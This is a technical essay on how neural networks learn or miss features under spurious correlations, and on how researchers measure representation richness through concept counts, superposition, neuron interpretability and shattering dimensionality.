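Copying can make a feature strong. For a linear head with the usual penalty on squared weights, 25 copies of a ±1 background neuron are equivalent to the single ±5 background coordinate in the earlier two-coordinate example. Copies of a spurious feature can therefore do harm as well as fail to help.

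### Why one run stops collecting features

Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, explain why training does not promote predictive redundancy. Let C_P(Φ) be the lowest expected loss that a linear head can reach with representation Φ on data from distribution P. They define Φ₁ as containing information that Φ₂ lacks if adding Φ₁'s features to Φ₂ lowers C_P.

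Suppose two training runs each find a representation that achieves the lowest possible loss. Joining the two can't lower the loss, so by this definition they carry equivalent information. But this equivalence holds only for the distribution P. One run might have learned the beak and the other the plumage, and the two representations would perform very differently on new data where only one of these features is still predictive.

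The same reasoning applies within a single run. Once the network has a good beak feature, a plumage feature would barely lower the training loss, so training does little to develop or keep it. A penalty on large weights (weight decay) also tends to remove features that seem unnecessary for the training task. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 on its representation. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%.

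Doimo and colleagues, however, found that clones appear only in networks trained with weight decay. The two results are compatible because copying a feature and collecting different features are separate processes. Weight decay even favours copies in one respect. Reading a feature from one neuron with weight 1 incurs a penalty of 1² = 1, while reading it from ten copies with weight 0.1 each incurs a penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

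The amount of data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the labels encoded with the model's help. A network should move from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the model's description. In the bird example, the background leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty per label and the beak leaves none. If describing the beak takes 1,000 more bits than describing the background, switching to the beak shortens the total after about 3,500 images. If the background always matched the label, switching would never shorten it. In tests on partly synthetic data, neural networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts.

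Addepalli and colleagues measured how much a network misses in that extreme case. Each of their training examples paired a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both always indicated the correct class. The network had a separate backbone for each. They then replaced the digit's representation with an average one, so that only the photograph could help:

| Training | Accuracy from the photograph alone |
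|---|---|
| ERM | 51.9% |
| ERM, head retrained with shuffled digits | 65.1% |
| Whole network trained with shuffled digits | 88.5% |

When the digits are shuffled, only the photograph predicts the label. Retraining the head recovers 13 points but fails to recover another 23. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' results on stacked images, where perfect correlations also left the harder feature poorly encoded.

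### Joining networks from different seeds

If different runs miss different features, joining their representations should recover some of the missing features. Zhang and Bottou trained several ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, froze them and concatenated their representations. They then fitted linear classifiers on the combined representation for ImageNet and three other datasets, including iNaturalist 2018, a large collection of plant and animal photographs.

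A joined network is also a larger network, so the experiments included two controls for size. One was a single ResNet-50 with wider layers. The other had the same architecture as four joined ResNet-50s but was trained as one network.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| One ResNet-50, twice as wide | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
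| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
| Four trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 93.1% |
| Ten trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |

Four separate networks beat the wide network of the same size by only 0.6 points on ImageNet but by 9.2 on iNaturalist. Size can't explain the gains, because the four networks also beat a wide network four times their size on every new task, although the larger network did slightly better on ImageNet.

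A single training run can leave parts of a network with few useful features. When the four parts were trained together as one network, a linear classifier on one part reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet's training images, while classifiers on the other three reached 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. One part learned nearly all the features the network used to classify the images, which left little training signal for the others.

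A single training run also seems to lose features that it learned earlier. In tests with one or five examples per class, Zhang and Bottou concatenated five snapshots of one network, taken at regular intervals during training with a large learning rate. The combined snapshots did about as well as five separate networks and much better than the best single snapshot.

Fine-tuning can undo the benefit of joining networks. Four joined networks fine-tuned together on iNaturalist reached 64.5% accuracy, about the same as one ResNet-50 (64.2%). Fine-tuning each network separately and then joining them gave 68.4%.

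These results are strong evidence that separate runs produce representations with different usable information. They don't show which features each run misses, and some of the gain could come from averaging out noise. They also cover only new classes, so they don't show what happens when a correlation in the training data stops holding.

The same study includes a test closer to that problem, using Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumours. Zhang and Bottou trained on three hospitals and tested on another. Starting from one ordinary network gave 66.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Starting from 20 joined networks gave 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Much of the improvement may come from no longer depending on a single run, which could be unlucky.

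Joining runs can't recover a feature that every run misses. This is a real risk when there is a strong spurious correlation, because every run can learn the same easy shortcut. Hermann and Lampinen's networks, for example, consistently favoured colour over shape.

### Methods that seek rich features

Several methods therefore push training toward features it would otherwise skip. Addepalli and colleagues require a second network to reconstruct the representation from the classifier's output, which discourages the head from using only the most copied feature. They first retrain the head under this requirement, then freeze it and retrain the backbone. On the pairs of digits and photographs, accuracy from the photograph alone rose from 51.9% to 68.1%. With a head retrained on shuffled digits, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 77.4%, so the backbone itself had learned more about the photographs.

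*Rich feature construction for the optimization-generalization dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) proposed a method known as Bonsai. It trains in several rounds, and later rounds concentrate on examples that earlier ones got wrong. A final network then learns to reproduce the outputs of all the rounds, which forces it to develop all their features at once. On Camelyon17, Bonsai reached 78.2% in Zhang and Bottou's comparison, better than the 20 joined networks. A later method, FeAT, also relies on misclassified examples but keeps training a single network.

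Both methods rely on misclassified training images to learn new features. If the background predicts every training label, there are no such images, and the model learns nothing new in later rounds. *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for FeAT, formally defines richness, and proposes an alternative method called DOREEN.

A feature is informative if a linear classifier that uses only this feature has a training loss of at most δ. S(Φ) is the set of distinct informative features in representation Φ. Φ₁ is richer than Φ₂ if S(Φ₁) contains everything in S(Φ₂) and at least one more feature.

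This definition improves on counting neurons because ten copies of the background count once, and the representation with beak, plumage and background is richer. But "informative" refers to the training data, so the background counts as much as the beak, and adding a second spurious feature makes a representation richer. Many pairs of representations also can't be ranked, such as {beak, background} and {plumage, background}, because neither contains the other.

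The definition also requires a list of the true features, which researchers don't have for real networks. Leng and colleagues instead measure diversity with the Vendi Score, which applies the entropy formula behind effective rank to a matrix of similarities between neurons. The score is close to its maximum in an untrained network, so high diversity means little unless the features are also informative. After the first stage of ERM training on coloured digits, the score and the accuracy under changed colours both declined, but other changes during training could have caused both declines.

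DOREEN trains two networks at once. Each minimizes its own classification loss plus a penalty for similar neurons, whether they are in the same network or in different ones. The final representation joins the two networks. The digit tests use two training environments in which colour matches the label to different degrees. At test time, colour matches the label in 90%, 50% or 10% of images, and the table gives the worst of the three accuracies. Each representation gets either an ordinary ERM head or one trained with V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments.

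| How often shape and colour match the label in training | Head | ERM features | Bonsai | FeAT | DOREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 80–90% | ERM | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 17.7% |
| Shape 75%, colour 80–90% | V-REx | 66.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.6% |
| Shape 90%, colour 75–80% | ERM | 73.8% | 71.0% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| Shape 90%, colour 75–80% | V-REx | 81.2% | 82.6% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
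| Shape 90%, colour 100% | ERM | 10.0% | – | 9.9% | 18.6% |
| Shape 90%, colour 100% | V-REx | 49.0% | – | 49.7% | 56.7% |

When colour is the better predictor in training, the choice of head matters far more than the choice of features. With DOREEN's features, an ordinary head still relies on colour and reaches only 17.7% accuracy, while a head trained with V-REx reaches 69.6%. V-REx reaches 66.0% with ERM's features, so the richer features help it only slightly.

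When colour always matched the label, Bonsai could not run and FeAT did no better than ERM, as the theory predicts. DOREEN did better, but its 56.7% is close to guessing between two classes. V-REx may partly explain the low score, since colour was equally reliable in both environments and their losses therefore did little to favour shape. A head fitted to data with balanced colours would have been a better test of whether the features encode shape.

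Changing only the seed made little difference here. With V-REx, an ensemble of separately trained networks scored 65.4% in the first setting and 51.5% in the last, while a single ERM network scored 66.0% and 49.0%. This supports the concern that separate runs tend to miss the same feature when they share an easy shortcut.

Other methods diversify the classifiers instead of the representation, training several to fit the same labels but disagree on unlabelled images. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that this is not enough by itself. On Waterbirds and a dataset of office objects, using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and adding more classifiers did not solve the problem.

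Leng and colleagues also fitted DFR heads to their features on three natural datasets. Compared with ERM, DOREEN raised the score from 95.1% to 96.9% on Camelyon17, from 42.0% to 45.1% on the satellite images of FMoW, and from 23.2 to 24.4 on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs scored by F1 (a combination of precision and recall). The joined representation comes from two networks, so its size could explain part of these gains. Comparing it with a pair of ERM networks of the same total width, scored with the same DFR heads, would separate the effect of the diversity penalty from that of adding a second network.

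## Counting the concepts a representation separates

Leng and colleagues' definition of richness requires a list of the true features. A concept count instead uses concepts that people have labelled in images. It tests directions in the representation, each of which can be a single neuron or a weighted sum of neurons, since either gives each image one number. Each direction is scored on how well it separates images with a concept from images without it, and a concept counts if at least one direction's score reaches a threshold. The result therefore depends on the labelled concepts, the directions tested, the score used and the threshold.

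### Matching neurons to labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made such a count for convolutional networks, where each neuron produces a map with one activation for each location in the image. They assembled Broden, a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, scenes, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies. The procedure has five steps:

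1. Run every Broden image through the network and record each neuron's activation maps.
2. For each neuron, find the activation level that it exceeds at 0.5% of all locations.
3. Enlarge the maps to the size of the images and mark the regions above that level.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the marked regions and the concept by the number in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
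5. If a neuron's highest IoU exceeds 0.04, label the neuron with that concept. Count the distinct labels.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 can exclude a concept even when a neuron's marked regions lie entirely within it. Suppose those regions cover 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 20%. The IoU is 0.5/20 = 0.025, so the concept does not count. Under these settings, no concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels could pass. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks. *Shape or Texture* (2021) warns that the absolute numbers depend on both the IoU threshold and the 0.5% setting. It also points out that Broden has no shape concepts, which limits its use for checking whether a network relies on texture or colour instead of shape.

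The count also depends on how well concepts line up with individual neurons. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. The rotation preserved all the information, but the number of distinct concepts counted fell by 80%.

The two-coordinate example shows how this happens. One neuron separates the birds and the other separates the backgrounds, so the count is 2. After a 45-degree rotation, the neurons output (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2. Each still separates the backgrounds, but neither separates the birds. For instance, c + s is −4 for a waterbird on land and +4 for a landbird on water. The count falls to 1, although a linear probe still separates the birds perfectly.

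Bau and colleagues took their result as evidence that training favours the neuron axes over arbitrary directions. The result also means that the count can fall without a loss of information. Batch normalization, for example, lowered the count considerably while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes the representation easier to rotate during training.

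Width also affects how many concepts a network matches. Tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 neurons and simplifying the layers after it produced a network that matched many more concepts, though its accuracy was 0.5 points lower. Widening the layer further, to 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts.

Across networks, the number of object concepts correlated positively with the accuracy of a new linear classifier for human actions. But the most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had fewer object concepts than the same architecture trained on scenes. Having more concepts helps with a new task only if they include the ones the task needs.

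### Robust and non-robust CLIP models

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, tested whether a concept count distinguishes robust image models from others. They compared 39 models:

- 16 robust CLIP models, which classify images by comparing them with text such as "an image of a lion";
- the same 16 models after fine-tuning on ImageNet;
- four networks trained from scratch on ImageNet labels;
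- three CLIP models pretrained on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with text that accompanied them online.

Robustness here concerns five other test sets for ImageNet classes, including sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. Models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on these sets too, so Crabbé and colleagues use a measure that corrects for this, called effective robustness. If a model's ImageNet accuracy is a, the accuracy expected on the shifted sets is the value p for which

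logit(p) = 0.76 × logit(a) − 1.49, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)).

Effective robustness is a model's actual accuracy on the shifted sets minus p, its expected accuracy there. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels scored 70% on ImageNet, so its expected accuracy was 30%. Its actual accuracy was also 30%, so its effective robustness was 0. OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture scored 60% on ImageNet but 44% on the shifted sets. Its expected accuracy was 23%, so its effective robustness was about 21 points.

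To count concepts, Crabbé and colleagues took the singular vectors of the head's weight matrix, which are perpendicular directions that together contain everything the head can use. For each Broden concept, they chose equal numbers of images with and without it and ranked them by their position along each direction. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is the share of images with the concept among those ranked so far, measured at each image that has the concept and then averaged. A concept counts if its average precision is at least 0.9 along some direction.

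In the rotated two-coordinate example, each neuron ranks the four images in the order waterbird, landbird, waterbird, landbird. The average precision for waterbirds is (1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. The bird concept would therefore count at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

The robust CLIP models encoded substantially more concepts than the fine-tuned models and the networks trained on labels. In the comparisons with OpenAI's CLIP, 77 to 105 concepts appeared only in the robust model, depending on the architecture. Alone, these results would suggest that a higher concept count is a sign of robustness.

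The results for the ImageNet-Captions models contradict that interpretation. None of the three models had any effective robustness, but two encoded about as many concepts as some robust models. The third encoded only slightly more concepts than the ResNet-50 trained on labels. These conclusions also held at thresholds of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95.

The paper also reports the average number of concepts per direction. This differs from the number of distinct concepts, because one concept can appear along several directions, but it can be used to compare models with the same architecture. The table covers the CLIP models with a ResNet-50 backbone. Effective robustness is calculated from the formula and the rounded accuracies.

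| Pretraining data | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted sets | Effective robustness (points) | Concepts per direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dataset | 60% | 44% | 21 | 3.0 |
| CC-12M | 36% | 27% | 14 | 5.3 |
| YFCC-15M | 32% | 18% | 7 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-Captions: titles | 25% | 9% | 0 | 10.5 |
| ImageNet-Captions: titles and descriptions | 27% | 9% | −1 | 10.5 |
| ImageNet-Captions: titles, descriptions and tags | 28% | 10% | 0 | 4.5 |

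The most robust model has the fewest concepts per direction, and two models with no robustness have the most. Six models are too few to establish that more concepts make a model less robust, but they show that a rich set of concepts does not guarantee robustness.

Crabbé and colleagues suggest that the number of concepts a representation separates depends mainly on the text used in training. This is plausible because captions can mention things that a class label leaves out, but most of the evidence comes from three small models. Oddly, adding tags lowered the number of concepts, which they suggest may be because tags are less diverse than titles and descriptions.

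Some concepts also count more than once. The paper's lists of best-separated concepts include "pantry" twice, under separate labels, and both "moon bounce" and "inflatable bounce game". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes a revised dataset, Broden+, whose creators merged very similar concepts and removed colours and rare concepts, leaving 1,002 of the original 1,197.

### Extreme activations

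A different measurement did distinguish the robust CLIP models from the non-robust ones. In many of them, a few neurons had activations far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues detected these outliers with kurtosis, which for a representation h with d entries is

(1/d) × Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries. They averaged this over the ImageNet test images. Normally distributed entries give a value of 3, while 99 zeros and a single 10 give about 98.

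All seven non-robust models had kurtosis near 3. Only robust models had high kurtosis, so within this pool high kurtosis reliably indicated robustness. Low kurtosis was much less informative. For two CoCa models, which also learn from images and text, fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6 and from 15.5 to 4.6. Their effective robustness fell from 24 to 14 points and from 34 to 21, so both stayed fairly robust after the outliers had mostly disappeared.

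Crabbé and colleagues suggest that pretraining on larger and more diverse data produces both outliers and robustness, so outliers may not be what makes a model robust. Kurtosis also depends on the choice of axes, since a rotation can spread an extreme activation over many neurons without changing any prediction.

The test sets for ImageNet shifts change the style and difficulty of images but do not isolate a correlation between a label and a background. CLIP did badly on the worst group of Waterbirds in Roder and Schweighofer's tests, so robustness to ImageNet shifts can't be used to measure robustness to spurious correlations.

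### Concepts found by luck

A count can include concepts that the representation does not encode at all. Cover's theorem, from 1965, shows how easily this happens with linear probes. It gives the number of ways to label n points with two classes so that a linear classifier with a bias term can separate them in d dimensions:

2 × Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d,

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The points must be in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line.

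For the four Waterbirds images in the two-coordinate example, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two labellings separate the images where bird and background match from those where they don't.

If n is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. A probe on ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons can therefore fit any labels for up to 2,049 images in general position. Broden includes concepts with as few as 10 images. A probe fitted to 10 images with such a concept and 10 without it would separate them even if the labels were random, so a count based on probes needs to test them on held-out images.

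Crabbé and colleagues avoid this problem by testing fixed directions, but searching many directions for the best match creates another problem. Five images with a concept and five without it can be ranked in 252 ways, counting only which positions hold images with the concept, and one of these rankings puts all five images with the concept first. If the concept is unrelated to the representation, each direction has a 1 in 252 chance of producing that ranking. Among 1,000 independent directions, about four would appear to detect the concept perfectly, and there is a 98% chance that at least one would.

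An average precision of 0.9 is easier to reach. Of the 252 possible orders, 8 meet this threshold, so about 32 directions would pass by chance. With ten images of each kind, 249 of the 184,756 possible orders meet it, and a meaningless concept would still be counted about 74% of the time.

The risk of a chance match falls quickly as the number of images grows, and at this threshold it is negligible for the average Broden scene, which has 38 images. Rare concepts are the main concern, especially when one representation has more directions to search than another. The singular vectors of a real head are not independent tests, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

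*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such errors with a well-known 2009 neuroscience demonstration, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports that probes and sparse autoencoders can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

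A concept count needs the same controls as a probe: a count with shuffled labels and a count for the untrained network, both using the same number of images and directions as the original count.

### More features than dimensions

A representation with d neurons can encode at most d features if the features must vary independently and a linear readout must recover their exact values. It can encode more if the network only needs to detect which features are present and few are present at once. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as representing more of these sparse features than there are neurons, in nearly perpendicular directions.

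Three features can fit in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present with strength 1, projecting the representation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of 0 identifies it correctly. When two are present, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same threshold identifies both. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the representation is zero, as it is when none are present.

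A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so neither effective rank nor the number of neurons caps the number of detectable features.

Polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things, can occur without superposition. In the rotated two-coordinate example, both neurons mix the bird with the background, but the representation has only two features in two dimensions.

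Anthropic (2023) considered neurons a poor unit for human understanding because so many are polysemantic. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find better units. They choose the number of units, called the dictionary size, before training the autoencoder, so a dictionary of 16,000 units doesn't show that the network has 16,000 features.

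Counting only the units that become active doesn't solve the problem. In a common design, each unit adds a vector of length 1 multiplied by its activation, and training penalizes the sum of the activations. Suppose a dictionary for the two-coordinate representation has four units, one for each direction along each axis. Rebuilding a waterbird on water takes an activation of 1 for the bird and 5 for the background, for a total of 6. If each unit instead stands for one combination of bird and background, a single activation of √26 ≈ 5.1 is enough. The penalty is lower for the second dictionary, even though it has no unit for "waterbird" and all four of its units become active across the data to represent only two features.

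Larger dictionaries can make further splits, giving gulls, pelicans and mallards separate units. The number of active units then depends on how finely the dictionary divides the data, the strength of the penalty and the images used.

### Neurons as units of counting

Recent work on language models has revived the case for treating neurons as features. The neurons are the hidden units in a model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide.

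*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons in modern networks are understandable. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% figure depends on definitions. It changes with how many weak activations one includes and whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

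*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In its example, a neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but contributes only one to the output, the name "John". In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions.

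Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reached a more qualified conclusion than Cammarata, a co-author. In a newer Qwen model, most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, but some were genuinely polysemantic. Most of the model's neurons belong to groups called experts, and the model uses only some experts for each token. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

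*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, tested whether this sparsity holds across 23 open models. Larger models could do without a greater share of their neurons for the same 2.9% rise in loss, but they needed more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply did not test the 90% estimate, and needing many neurons does not rule out each having a clear role.

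Together, these studies make neurons a more reasonable unit to examine than they seemed in 2023, at least in language models. But the number of neurons is still not a count of features, because many neurons can encode the same feature. The many colour neurons in Addepalli and colleagues' digit network could each pass as single-purpose, but together they would count as only one concept, the spurious feature colour.

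Granularity is also a problem here. Cammarata found that a single neuron in smaller image networks covers many kinds of car, while larger networks have separate neurons for specific kinds. A count of distinct neuron labels would rise with width, although both smaller and larger networks can tell cars from everything else.

### Shattering dimensionality

Neuroscientists have a measure that needs no list of concepts. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, start from a set of experimental conditions and consider every way of dividing them into two equal groups, called a balanced dichotomy. Eight conditions give 35 balanced dichotomies. Shattering dimensionality is the accuracy of a linear classifier on held-out trials, averaged over all of them. (Manifold capacity asks a related question about whole clouds of representations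 instead of single conditions.)

The four Waterbirds groups have three balanced dichotomies: bird type, background type, and whether the two match. The next table gives a linear probe's accuracy on each.

| Representation | Bird | Background | Match | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and background: c, s | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| Background only: s | 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
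| Bird only: c | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Bird, background and their product: c, s, c × s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A random point for each group, in many dimensions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The measure detects the loss of a feature but gives the same value whether the bird or the background is missing. A representation also scores higher if it separates matching from mismatched images, even though this doesn't help to identify a bird. The measure needs no list of concepts, but someone still has to choose the conditions. With 16 conditions there are 6,435 balanced dichotomies, most of which don't correspond to any concept a person would name.

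The last row of the table shows that a representation can have a maximal score and still generalize poorly. Bernardi and colleagues test generalization by fitting a classifier to some conditions and applying it to others. With the two-coordinate representation, a bird classifier fitted only to images on water learns to use c, and it works equally well on land. If each group has a random position, the positions of birds on water give no information about those of birds on land, so on average the classifier is right half the time on land. A network needs nearly the same kind of generalization when its training data contain a spurious correlation and one of the groups is missing.

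A representation can separate many dichotomies and still support generalization to new conditions. Bernardi and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys that had learned to switch between two sets of rules. In the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, a linear classifier could decode many dichotomies (ways of splitting the conditions into two groups), and classifiers for several variables also worked on conditions they had not been fitted to. Simulated neural networks showed both properties too.

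Learning can lower shattering dimensionality. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned which combinations of colour and shape led to a reward. Neither colour nor shape alone predicted the reward. Colour, shape and an irrelevant difference in width gave eight conditions and 35 dichotomies. As the monkeys learned, average decoding accuracy over these dichotomies fell. Colour, shape and width became harder to decode, but the combination that predicted the reward did not. The share of variance along the strongest direction rose from 46.6% to 58.1%.

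Training changed Hermann and Lampinen's image networks in a similar way, enhancing the target attribute and suppressing the others. The monkeys' representations became poorer by a count that weights all dichotomies equally, but they kept the information that predicted the reward. The loss would matter if the rule changed so that colour or shape alone predicted the reward.

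## Why a classifier follows one feature rather than another

The tests on stacked images showed that a classifier can ignore a feature that always predicts the label in training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar 2020 test in which Shah and colleagues paired handwritten digits with photographs. Larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and ensembles all failed to make the classifier use the photographs.

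The two features in that test were equally predictive, so something else must have determined which one the classifier followed. For linear classifiers, much of this depends on feature strength, and the two-coordinate example shows how.

### The maximum-margin classifier

Suppose the background matches the bird in every training image. The training set then contains only waterbirds on water, at (c, s) = (1, 5) with label +1, and landbirds on land, at (−1, −5) with label −1. A head outputs w_c·c + w_s·s. The margin is the label times this output, and it is positive when the prediction is right. Both kinds of image have the margin w_c + 5w_s.

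Many heads give a margin of 1. One uses only the bird (w_c = 1, w_s = 0), and another uses only the background (w_c = 0, w_s = 1/5). The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The bird-only head has a sum of 1 and the background-only head has a sum of 0.04, because a large coordinate needs only a small weight. The minimum, 1/26 ≈ 0.038, comes from weights proportional to the data:

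w_c = 1/26, w_s = 5/26.

On training images, the bird contributes 1/26 to the margin and the background 25/26. For a waterbird on land, the two conflict, so the margin is 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26. The classifier gives the bird some weight but gets every mismatched image wrong.

If the core coordinate is ±a and the spurious one is ±b, the margin on an example where they conflict is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). The classifier therefore always follows the stronger feature, and a feature twice as strong as the other contributes four times as much to the margin.

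When a linear head can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves its weights toward the maximum-margin direction, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly include the margin. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that this convergence is generally slow, at a rate of 1/log t after t steps, so a real head may stop well short of that direction. The slow rate doesn't matter in this example, because every step from zero weights already points along (1, 5). The paper also analyses data with several shortcuts, only some of which an intervention has broken. In one case, the maximum-margin classifier relies entirely on the unbroken shortcuts, and its accuracy is 0% when they all flip.

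Training also fits strong features faster. With a squared-error loss, the error along a direction with variance λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. When 95% of backgrounds match, the variances along the example's two directions are about 25.8 and 0.2. By the time the error along the first direction has fallen to 1% of its starting value, about 97% of the error along the second remains. The first direction is mostly background, so a head whose training stops early will follow the background. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives a similar early advantage for features that explain more variance, but finds that noise in the data and in the optimization can change this advantage later in training.

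### Memorizing the exceptions

A single exception, such as a waterbird on land, should change the result. This example requires w_c − 5w_s to be at least 1, and the smallest head that meets both this condition and the original one is w_c = 1, w_s = 0, which ignores the background completely.

But real representations have thousands of coordinates, so a head can often fit an exception by using some peculiarity of that image. Suppose one more coordinate is 5 for the waterbird on land and 0 for every other image. The smallest head now gives the bird and the background a weight of 1/6 each and the extra coordinate a weight of 1/3. Its squared weights add up to 1/6, far less than the bird-only head's 1. This is head A (c + s) with a memorized exception. It classifies every training image correctly but misclassifies a new waterbird on land, which has a margin of 1/6 − 5/6 = −2/3.

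The head still misclassifies new mismatched images if there are fewer than 6 exceptions, each with its own private coordinate. The number of matching images doesn't matter, because they all impose the same condition.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result. In their data, the core feature determines the label perfectly, the shortcut is multiplied by a factor B, and the remaining coordinates are random noise. If the shortcut is wrong for few enough examples, and B and the number of noise coordinates are large enough, the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. They also trained a linear model with 300 coordinates on 1,000 examples, where the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of them. The model classified every training example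 correctly, but on new data it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

That model had fewer weights than training examples, so the problem can occur without overparameterization. It can also occur when the core feature is perfect.

Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that push all margins toward the same value, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut has larger margins on examples where the shortcut predicts the correct label. They prove that with more examples than coordinates, a classifier with equal margins on all the training data uses only the core feature. This condition matters because, in the example with one private coordinate, head A with its memorized exception and the bird-only head both give every training image a margin of exactly 1, so equal margins don't favour either head.

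### Whitening

Holstege and colleagues give the general form of the preference for strength. Let λ_k be the variance along the k-th principal direction of the representation, and let v_k be the head's weight along that direction times √λ_k. Up to sign, v_k is the standard deviation that the direction contributes to the output. Among the heads that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the maximum-margin classifier minimizes

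Σ v_k² / λ_k.

Each direction has a penalty inversely proportional to its variance. If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird a variance of 1, the same contribution to the output incurs 25 times the penalty if it comes through the bird. The usual penalty on squared weights has the same effect when the data are not separable, since it adds a multiple of the sum of these penalties to the loss.

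Holstege and colleagues measure how much a head relies on strong directions by dividing the variance of its output by the sum of its squared weights. On balanced groups in the two-coordinate example, this gives (1 + 25)/2 = 13 for head A and (36 + 25)/37 ≈ 1.6 for head B (6c + s). The maximum is 25, for a head that uses only the background. Unlike effective rank or CKA between backbones, this measure can differ between two heads on the same representation.

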